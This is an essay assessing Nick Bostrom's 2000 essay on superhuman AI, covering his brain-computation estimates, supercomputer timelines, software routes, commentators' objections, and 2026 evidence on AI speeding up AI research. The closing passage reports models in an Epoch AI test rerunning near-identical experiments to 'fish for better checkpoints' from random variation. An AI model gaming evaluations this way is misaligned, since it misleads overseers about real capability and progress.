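# Nick Bostrom's essay "When Machines Outsmart Humans"

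## What does the essay argue, and where did it come from?

In the short essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that within fifty years people could well build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals and then surpasses human intelligence. He argues that this would affect almost every part of life, so it deserves serious attention now. Bostrom wrote the essay in 1999 and put it on his website in 2000. The journal *Futures* printed it in 2003 with five commentaries. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller and is his best-known work.

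### The author and the text

In 1999 Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, but he also had technical training. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists undergraduate study of artificial intelligence at Gothenburg and a 1996 master's thesis in computational neuroscience, the study of how brains compute. He finished the doctorate in 2000, lectured at Yale until 2002 and moved to Oxford in 2003. According to Edge's biographical note, *Nick Bostrom*, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to get the public thinking about technologies that might enhance human capacities.

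Much of the essay condenses a longer and more technical paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), in which Bostrom argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The essay has the same range of estimates for the brain's computing power, the same plan of copying the brain's methods, and the same sentence thanking the same five readers. Bostrom extended the forecast period, however, from about 2033 to about 2050.

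It is slightly unclear when Bostrom wrote the essay. He gives the date as 1999 in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his 2003 reply to the commentators, but only because one of them, Graham Molitor, had noticed that the supercomputer he called the world's fastest no longer was. Some of the wording seems to date from the summer of 2000. A sentence about IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer appears almost word for word in a postscript that Bostrom added to the 1998 paper on 28 August 2000. The essay also ends with a list of seven kinds of issue that AI will affect, from social and political to scientific and environmental. The same seven appear in the same order in the brief for a contest on the world in 2050, run by *The Economist* and Shell, which Hanson (2000), in *Economist essay contest on 2050*, forwarded to a mailing list that July. Bostrom probably reworked a 1999 draft with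 the contest in view, but that is a guess from the wording.

Bostrom said he would submit a different piece. Tymes, in *Re: The World in 2050* (2000), quoted a note in which Bostrom offered his contest entry for comment and admitted that the judges probably had not expected a dialogue. In that dialogue, *The World in 2050* (2000), three guests on a broadcast of August 2050 argue about nanotechnology and surveillance. Nobody in their world has yet transferred a human mind to a computer, and one guest still talks of greater-than-human intelligence as something humanity needs to get. Bostrom thus wrote a picture of 2050 that apparently leaves out human-level AI in the same year that he put online an essay warning against such pictures. He did attach a note telling readers not to put much weight on the timeline, and the essay doesn't rule out such a scenario. Still, the dialogue is a hint that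 he wasn't firmly committed to the fifty-year date.

KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, published the essay on 30 April 2001. The journal *Futures* published it in 2003, in volume 35, issue 7. The essay ran to six pages and the commentaries on it to 27, and Bostrom replied in issue 8. He calls one critic "Ellen Jenkins" in the text of his reply and "Jenkins, S." in the references, but the Dutch national library's catalogue of the journal's contents lists Anne Jenkins. The other commentators were Jerry Ravetz, Steve Fuller, Rakesh Kapoor and Molitor. By Bostrom's account, Molitor accepted all of the main claims.

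### The forecasts he built on

Bostrom begins by conceding that the annals of AI "are littered with broken promises". Early researchers had raised expectations they could not meet, and according to his 1998 paper, progress nearly stopped in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s a few writers started forecasting again, this time with growth in computing power to extrapolate from.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the boldest prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Bostrom cites him for the idea of a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Bostrom took much of his case about hardware from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match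 the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. The essay's only figure, a chart of computing power over time, comes from that paper. Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), is also the number Moravec (1998) reached in *Power and Presence* by scaling up from the retina.

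Kurzweil made a similar argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He held that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade and that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process. Bostrom had written his essay before this piece appeared, so it cannot have been a source.

Bostrom is more cautious than Kurzweil or Vinge. He calls Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, "merely an observed regularity" and says it could stop at any time, while Kurzweil treats it as a law. Bostrom also allows that AI research may hit diminishing returns instead of producing the runaway improvement Vinge expects, and says there is no clear way to predict which will happen.

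Bostrom is less convincing when he reports that "leading researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics" had recently forecast intelligent machines within fifty years. Some serious researchers did hold this view, but they were a small circle, and he belonged to it. In *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), he told a mailing list about the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which included Moravec's paper. He does not say what share of the field agreed with the forecast, and in the reply he accepts that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous, conscious AI was possible at all.

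### The argument in steps

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the general-purpose kind that people have. A human-level AI is a machine with that kind of intelligence, rather than skill at one narrow task, and he offers no more precise test. His 1998 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition leaves open what the superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious.

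The essay's conclusion is about machines with "greater-than-human intelligence", a phrase that Bostrom does not define and that sets a lower standard. A machine that thought exactly like a person but a hundred times faster would presumably meet it. His 1998 paper mentions the name "weak superintelligence" for such a machine.

With those terms in hand, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An effective AI needs hardware, software, and input/output devices through which it can perceive and act.
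2. Cameras, speakers and robot arms already provide the input and output.
3. Hardware as powerful as the human brain will almost certainly exist well before 2050.
4. The software is possible in principle, because human brains already do the job. Researchers might get it by learning how the brain works, or by scanning one particular brain in detail and simulating it, and either could happen within fifty years.
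5. So human-level AI may exist within fifty years.
6. If it does, people will be able to copy it at almost no cost, greater-than-human AI will soon follow, other technologies will advance faster, and the machines will be potential agents in their own right, more than mere tools.
7. A possibility with consequences on that scale deserves serious attention now.

The steps differ a good deal in strength. Bostrom treats input and output as settled and hardware as close to certain. About software he says only that it seems reasonable to take the possibility seriously. All three have to be in place together, and the probability of a conjunction can never exceed the probability of its least likely part:

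P(hardware and software and input/output) ≤ P(software)

If the other two requirements are nearly certain to be met, the forecast depends almost entirely on software. For software, Bostrom offers only "general plausibility-arguments", which show at most that it "may" be developed. All his figures and dates are about hardware, where he has the least to prove.

The essay also omits or hurries two further steps. One is that somebody has to choose to build such a machine. Bostrom's 1998 paper had a section on this, arguing that every advance towards superintelligence is profitable, that the military has its own reasons to pursue it, and that a ban would be hard to agree on and enforce. The essay has no such section, although its conclusion is about what people *will* build.

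The other gap is that steps 1 to 5 concern human-level AI within fifty years, while the conclusion concerns greater-than-human AI within the same period. The conclusion follows only if human-level AI arrives early enough to leave time for the next step. Bostrom expects the interval to be brief, and human-level AI might come in 2030, so the gap hardly matters if the claim is only that greater-than-human AI is possible within the period. It does matter if the claim is about probability, because scenarios in which human-level AI arrives at the very end of the period no longer count unless the next step is almost immediate.

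### What the opening move establishes

Bostrom first argues against ignoring the possibility of human-level AI. He says we shouldn't conclude that AI will never exist just because earlier predictions failed or because the idea is frightening. Assuming that AI is impossible or thousands of years away is, in his view, at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argues that anyone who describes the world of 2050 and "simply postulates" that it has no human-level AI is making a large assumption that could well be false.

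This works as an answer to someone who says "never". A string of failed forecasts is evidence that forecasters are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, and some evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that AI is impossible. The 1998 paper adds, and the essay briefly repeats, that the early attempts ran on computers with about the power of an insect's brain, so they could not have succeeded whatever the programmers did. Those failures are therefore not a fair guide to what is possible on more powerful hardware.

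Bostrom goes further in the 1998 paper, concluding that the stagnation "does not have much bearing" on AI's future chances because its cause is gone. This conclusion is too hasty. If weak hardware was enough to guarantee failure, the failures provide very little evidence about whether the software was also out of reach, so a forecaster has to find that evidence elsewhere.

The track record also counts against predictions of when AI will arrive, which are separate from the claim Bostrom defends. People had wrongly said that AI was a few decades away, and he was now saying that it might be five decades away. A sceptic could grant that AI is possible, and that nobody can rule it out for 2050, and still doubt any particular date because of that record. Bostrom's opening argument does little to answer this sceptic.

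The essay's opening does shift the burden of proof. Futurists have to give a reason for including human-level AI in their picture of 2050 or for leaving it out. This mattered for the readers of *Futures*, because Bostrom says in his reply that he wanted futurists in particular to start discussing real AI in earnest. But even if it is unwarranted to assume either that human-level AI will exist by 2050 or that it won't, the odds need not be even. People who put the chance at 2 per cent or at 80 per cent could all accept every sentence of the opening.

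### Possible, or probable?

The essay's first conclusion is modest. Bostrom writes that there is "no warrant for dismissing the possibility" of greater-than-human machines within fifty years, and that the possibility "merits serious attention". Three years later, at the start of the reply, he describes the essay as having defended a stronger claim, that "substantial probability should be assigned" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years.

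These are different claims. Nobody should dismiss a 2 per cent chance of something enormous, but few people would call it a substantial probability. The essay's language was never uniform, though. In the abstract, Bostrom says that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear" in the next half century, which leans towards the later version. He also calls the article an outline of "the case for" thinking so, a phrase he had used in the 1998 paper. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and did not mean to deny that there was a case against. He also put his own odds of superintelligence by 2033 below one half.

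Bostrom did not need the stronger premise. His reply argues that the subject deserves serious attention because the probability is substantial and the consequences are immense. But if the consequences are immense, even a small probability justifies some attention, so the essay's weaker premise would have supported the same conclusion and given his critics less to attack.

The difference between "no warrant for dismissing" and "substantial probability" matters most when the essay is judged as a forecast. A common measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If greater-than-human AI arrives by 2050, a forecaster who said 2 per cent scores about 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, and one who said 50 per cent scores 0.25. If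 it does not arrive, the first scores 0.0004 and the second still scores 0.25. Bostrom's "no warrant for dismissing" is compatible with both forecasts, so no outcome in 2050 could prove it wrong, and it would deserve little credit if the AI arrived. The outcome would count for or against "substantial probability", but without a number nobody can say how much.

The fifty-year deadline falls in 2049 if counted from when Bostrom wrote the essay and in 2053 if counted from the reply, while the essay itself mentions 2050. Only the narrower claims are firm enough to check one by one, above all the claim that the best supercomputer would reach the upper estimate of the brain's processing power before 2019.

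## Were the hardware and software forecasts right?

Bostrom's hardware forecast came true almost to the year, with some luck. His software forecast was less accurate. He was right that the machines would have to learn, but he expected the method to come from neuroscience, and it mostly didn't.

### How much computing does a brain do?

In the essay Bostrom puts the brain's processing power somewhere between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS. One MIPS is a million operations per second (ops), so the range is 10^14 to 10^17 ops. The working is in his 1998 paper, where Bostrom gets the upper figure by counting the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons:

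10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom treats each bit as one operation and rounds the result down to 10^17. He thinks the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because neurons often fire in large groups to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a computer might not need to copy that redundancy.

The lower figure is Moravec's. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second, and robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate neurons a thousand at a time.

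Bostrom describes this method slightly wrongly. Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume, whereas Bostrom says he multiplied the computing power of a single neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only a thousand, so scaling by neuron count would have produced 10^12 ops. Neither man defends his choice of measure, and the lower estimate could be a hundred times too high if neuron count is the right one.

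Even without that complication, the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. That is ten doublings, or twenty years if computing power doubles every two years.

### Did supercomputers get there in time?

To predict that the best supercomputer would reach 10^17 ops before 2019, Bostrom started from IBM's planned Blue Gene machine, which was supposed to exceed 10^15 ops around 2005, and then assumed a "conservative" doubling time of two years. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings:

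2005 + (6.6 × 2 years) ≈ 2018

The calculation is conservative only from 2005 onwards. By the essay's own figures, the best machine of the day ran at about 10^13 ops, so IBM's plan implied that speed would double every nine months for five years. If Bostrom had started from the existing machine in 2000 and used the two-year doubling throughout, he would have needed 13.3 doublings and arrived at about 2026. Relying on IBM's plan therefore brought the forecast forward by eight years. He also extrapolated further than he had earlier thought wise, having said in the 1998 paper that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

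IBM missed the target. The table's entry for Blue Gene/L comes from Bostrom's 2005 postscript. The entries for later machines come from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, as reported in *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*, TOP500's 2018 announcement of a new leader, and *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Date | Machine | Measured speed (ops) | Average doubling time since previous row |
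|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | Blue Gene/L (US) | 2.6 × 10^14 | |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner (US) | 1.03 × 10^15 | 16 months |
| June 2018 | Summit (US) | 1.22 × 10^17 | 17 months |
| June 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2.20 × 10^18 | 23 months |

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's lower estimate by 2005, within the range of 2004 to 2008 that Bostrom had given in 1998. But it was far short of 10^15 ops. In June 2008, according to HPCwire's *The View from the Top* (2008), it and its successor Blue Gene/P were still below half that speed. Roadrunner, another IBM machine, reached 10^15 three years late. If speed had doubled every two years from then, it would have reached 10^17 in about 2021. But growth was fast enough to make up for the late start, and Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018.

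The Chinese machine Sunway TaihuLight, which topped the list before Summit, had come close. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier 2018) lists it at 93 petaflops, or 9.3 × 10^16 ops. The Next Platform put this at 74.2 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak, which makes that peak about 1.25 × 10^17 ops.

Rounding helped Bostrom too. His multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^17, and Summit reached half of that. His 1998 paper gave dates of 2015 if computing power doubled every twelve months and 2024 if it doubled every eighteen. Those dates fit the unrounded figure, but the essay used the rounded one, which brought the date forward by more than two years. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed the unrounded figure in 2020, too late for the essay's forecast but well within the 1998 range.

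The units don't match exactly either. The supercomputer speeds count double-precision floating-point operations (the definition in OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with about sixteen significant digits. MIPS counts instructions of any kind, and Bostrom's upper estimate counts bits. Measured speed also depends on the task. TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. LineShine also came first on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on fetching data from memory, but with only 2.2 × 10^16 ops, about 1 per cent of its TOP500 speed. By that measure, no ranked machine has reached Bostrom's upper estimate. A brain simulation would also fetch a lot of data, because each neuron sends signals to thousands of synapses, so HPCG may be the fairer comparison.

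This is all consistent with the essay's looser claim that brain-level hardware would almost certainly exist "well before 2050". On the headline measure, such hardware arrived three decades before 2050, while on HPCG, performance still has to double a little more than twice to reach that level.

### Running a brain is different from training one

Bostrom added "a few years" to his forecast because AI researchers might not get time on a supercomputer in a government laboratory. Moravec expected a longer delay. He thought AI would have to wait until brain-level hardware cost about $1,000, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were cheaper.

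Companies have bought enormous amounts of hardware specifically for AI. The combined capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Traditional supercomputers now have lower priority, as AI data centres are taking the new hardware, according to Shilov in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Only 27 systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list were new, the fewest ever.

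They needed so much because Bostrom's figure covers only part of the job. The estimate of 10^17 ops is a speed, the rate at which a finished mind would have to run. Training a model takes a total amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest known training run, by the count of the research group Epoch AI, is that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine running at exactly Bostrom's upper estimate would need:

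5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^17 per second = 5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 160 years

At its headline speed, LineShine would need about seven years. This comparison is rough because AI chips usually work with less precise numbers. Hardware at the 2018 milestone was therefore more than fast enough to run a system like this, but far too slow to build one in a useful time.

Other models have used less. Anthropic has said that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A brain would take about 32 years to do that much computing if the upper estimate of 10^17 ops is right, or 32,000 years at Moravec's estimate. The company's largest models may have used more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* includes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos.

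Bostrom said his machine would start out like a toddler and need teaching, but his hardware estimate didn't include the computing power for teaching it. A machine that only matched the brain's speed might take as long as a child to educate, and researchers would want to try many designs. Moravec came closer when he imagined big computers "at the factory", perhaps with a thousand times the power of a robot's own processor, working through large training sets and then copying the results into many robots.

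### Where did the software come from?

Bostrom described two routes to the software, and in the 1998 paper he argued most fully for copying the brain's learning principles. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can take part in reading Braille. Bostrom concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose learner, that genes specify little of its detail, and that the brain may use as few as two or three learning rules. He therefore thought neuroscientists would not have to discover very much, and he made "a wild guess" that they might know enough by 2012.

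The ferret experiments are good evidence that the recipe is short, but much weaker evidence that anyone would find it soon, since a short recipe can still be hard to discover. Bostrom supported the date mainly by arguing that computational neuroscience had advanced a lot in the previous fifteen years and was getting better instruments.

Engineers made most of their later progress with backpropagation, a method Bostrom had discounted. It trains an artificial neural network by comparing the network's output with the right answer and passing the error backwards, adjusting each connection to make the error smaller. Bostrom knew the method well but had two objections. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rises steeply with size. It also needs a precise error for every output, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback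 would come from outside "certain well-defined specialized tasks".

Human writing solved the feedback problem. When a network learns to predict the next word of a text, the text itself supplies the right answer, and there is an enormous amount of text. Developers now train language models on this task first, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the reinforcement stage as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things. Bostrom had expected a superficially similar approach. He favoured Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together and needs no right answers, supplemented by learning from rewards.

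Bostrom was right that big networks would be very expensive to train, but he underrated how much the hardware progress he forecast would help make them affordable. In 2012, the year he had named in his guess about neuroscience, a network of some 650,000 neurons called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest after training by backpropagation. Developers have kept using more computation since then, and Epoch AI finds that the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Moravec's paper fits this history better. He argued that as researchers get faster machines, AI performance improves and learning from examples takes over from hand-coding. His evidence included programs that read print and a speech recogniser trained on hundreds of hours of recordings.

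Bostrom still deserves some credit for correctly predicting that the successful software would not be "an explicitly coded mature artificial intelligence". In 1998 he also expected that simple standardised units could replace real neurons in an intelligent network and that many designs would work about equally well, and this looks right now. He allowed that there may be "other ways that we have not yet thought of" that would be faster. This caveat keeps the forecast from being wrong about the method, but it deserves little credit as a prediction because it covers almost any outcome.

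In the symposium, Jenkins, as Bostrom quotes her, accused him of confusing progress on AI's "immediate and plausible goals" with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. He replied that his argument did not depend on what researchers were currently aiming at. This was a fair answer, and he could have added that work on a narrow goal can also lead to more general systems. The network design behind today's language models, for example, came out of work in 2017 on machine translation, a very immediate goal.

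### What happened to brain emulation?

The other route, known as whole brain emulation or uploading, has progressed much more slowly. Bostrom imagines tiny machines taking apart a frozen brain and recording the position of every neuron and synapse. A computer would then simulate the brain in detail. He presents this as the more "science-fiction-like" approach, with the advantage that it requires no insight into higher thought.

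By 2005 Bostrom was following the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which planned to build an accurate software replica of a column of 10,000 cortical neurons within two to three years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons.

Mapping has gone better than simulation. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and about 1.5 million times the volume of the mouse sample. Bostrom's method requires both a wiring map and an understanding of how each type of neuron behaves. None of the leading AI models of 2026 was made by scanning a brain.

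Emulation may also need far more hardware than the essay suggests. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at Blue Brain's level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, roughly nine times LineShine's headline speed. Even that looks low, because Blue Brain had 22.8 × 10^12 ops for 10,000 neurons, and scaling up to the 10^11 neurons in his original estimate gives more than 2 × 10^20. He may have counted only the cortex. Nobody knows how much of the detail an emulation could leave out, so it is unclear whether 10^17 ops would be enough.

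### Was input and output really trivial?

Bostrom devoted three sentences of the essay to input and output and called the problem "trivial". Jenkins considered this his "most astounding claim". She thought he was equating signal processing with human experience, which includes "cultural and social frameworks" and the role of emotion in perception. Bostrom denied assuming this and pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can develop normal cognitive faculties through channels much narrower than a computer's. He chose the passages he quoted from Jenkins, so her full case may have been stronger.

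His reply is incomplete because people with such deficits still have human brains. Their development shows that a narrow channel is enough for a human brain. That finding would also apply to a faithful copy of one, which is what Bostrom had in mind, but it is weak evidence about a machine that learns in some other way.

Language models have since filled much of that gap, in Bostrom's favour. They learned mostly from text, without a body and largely without senses, although many now also handle images and sound. The text supplied a good deal of what Jenkins said was missing. People have written down their customs, arguments, jokes and feelings in huge quantities, and a model that learns to predict this writing has to pick up much of what it contains. Jenkins was right that cameras and robot arms would not provide a culture, but she seems not to have considered that a machine might learn one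 from text.

Machines that act in the physical world are a harder test for Bostrom. His 1998 paper quotes Moravec's remark that robots were already "driving themselves cross country". But Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix, and such taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Cameras and steering motors were already available, though Waymo's cars also use laser scanners and radar. Most of the delay was in getting a computer to understand the sensor data and react safely to rare events. Bostrom could call that a software problem and keep his claim about devices, but then "trivial" covers much less than a reader would suppose. For robots that do housework, the devices are also part of the problem, especially hands with a good sense of touch.

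### Would the software drown in bugs?

Jerry Ravetz wrote that anyone who knew how often IT systems malfunction would soon be cured of "fantasies about those Turing machines just getting smarter and smarter". Bostrom took him to mean that as software gets more complex, it becomes so bulky and full of bugs that the faults cancel out the gains from faster computers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was arguing something similar at the time.

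Bostrom answered that this was at most a problem for classical AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand and one mistake can stop the whole program. Brains are built from unreliable parts and still work reliably in most circumstances. An AI modelled on the brain could tolerate noise and errors in the same way.

Bostrom was right on the narrow point, even though language models are not close copies of the brain. The code that runs a language model is fairly short. The model's abilities depend on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers routinely round those numbers to save memory with little loss of quality. The kind of complexity Ravetz described did not stop these systems from improving.

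But a system that tolerates internal errors can still give wrong answers. Where a conventional program might crash, a language model may produce a fluent and confident falsehood, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Developers treat their lack of understanding of these models as a reason for caution. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, for laboratories to set limits on how capable their models may become and to pass each limit only when they can better understand and monitor what the models do.

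## Are the four consequences he foresaw happening?

Bostrom expected four things to follow soon after human-level AI: cheap copies of AIs, machines far beyond human ability, faster progress in other fields, and machines that act as agents. All four have begun in some form, even though no machine yet has the full range of human abilities.

### How close are today's systems to human level?

Bostrom wrote that nothing then existed that "even resembles an intelligent machine", if intelligence meant "general-purpose smartness". That is clearly out of date. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical diagnosis, and it beats specialists at some tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), Anthropic's model, given up to 12 hours to improve a working program, did better than the experts on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks.

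Models do worse at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

AI models are also weak judges of which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77 per cent, and random guessing would agree on 50 per cent.

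Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says this unevenness arises because developers can let a model practise mathematics and coding millions of times, with a computer checking the answers. He says an AI that learned to run a café the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

By the essay's loose standard, today's models are general but not yet human-level. A machine with a person's general-purpose intelligence should be able to do an office job well enough to satisfy an employer.

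### Are extra minds almost free?

Bostrom's first consequence, that artificial minds are easy to copy, follows almost from the definition of software. Anyone who has one artificial mind can copy the file, so a second costs next to nothing "apart from hardware requirements".

A good example came in September 2026, when Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, which is equivalent to ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent does as much in an hour as a person does.

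It is less clear how much the agents discovered. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), CNN quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the copies did a lot of work partly under human direction.

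Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Bostrom's conclusion that artificial minds could "quickly come to exist in great numbers" therefore depends on how many chips people can make and pay for.

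Steve Fuller, one of the commentators in *Futures*, objected that Bostrom was making a common mistake of futurologists, who see history as led by elites. In Fuller's view, history depends on knowledge that a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use. He would take Bostrom's concerns more seriously if he had some reason to think that superhuman computers would be "readily available to ordinary middle class people across the globe".

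Bostrom wrote that he did not know how long it would take for AI to become widely available, but that even a few AIs controlled by only a few people could change a great deal. For example, the first AIs might design molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could copy themselves and then manufacture computers, food or weapons for everyone.

Wide access to AI came sooner and more simply, over the internet. More than a billion people now use AI, although none of them has a machine that is superhuman in all areas. Fuller had said that computers were distinctive because existing machines would spread to more people, who would use them for "profit, war, instruction or fun". This was a good prediction, but it removes his reason for setting Bostrom's concerns aside, since ordinary people would probably get a superhuman system through the same channels.

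The public might get the strongest models late, or in a limited form. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Companies also keep stronger models for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that counting Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate of the company's current pace of improvement from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace. For now Bostrom's reply holds up well, because some of the largest effects may come from models that only their makers can use.

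### Will machines soon be far beyond us?

The essay's second consequence rests on a short calculation. If computing speed doubles every two years, fourteen years bring seven doublings:

2^7 = 128

A machine that matched a person at the start would then think 128 times as fast, doing a year's worth of human thinking in less than three days. Bostrom adds that better software would probably speed up progress further.

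But the calculation is only about speed, and his conclusion is about "intellectual abilities that vastly surpass those of any human". Speed does help, because a faster thinker can try more approaches and check more of its work. But someone who lacks the key idea for a proof may still lack it after 128 years. To argue that the machines would also think better, Bostrom needs the improvements in software, and he says very little about where they would come from. His most interesting suggestion is that the machines would make them by designing their own successors.

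#### Is AI already improving AI?

In 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, look for this effect. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

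The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without such help.

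Outsiders can't fully check how much AI R&D at Anthropic has accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The published numbers support some acceleration, but it would be slight at the bottom of the range.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from other research skills. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test described experiments, and a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

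Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

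Models are getting to a good answer with much less experimenting, but the quality of their final results is improving no faster than before. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The tasks were also unusually tidy. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models lost about half their efficiency or more, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result is easy to overstate.

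Epoch AI tested invention more directly by giving two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The goal was to match a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

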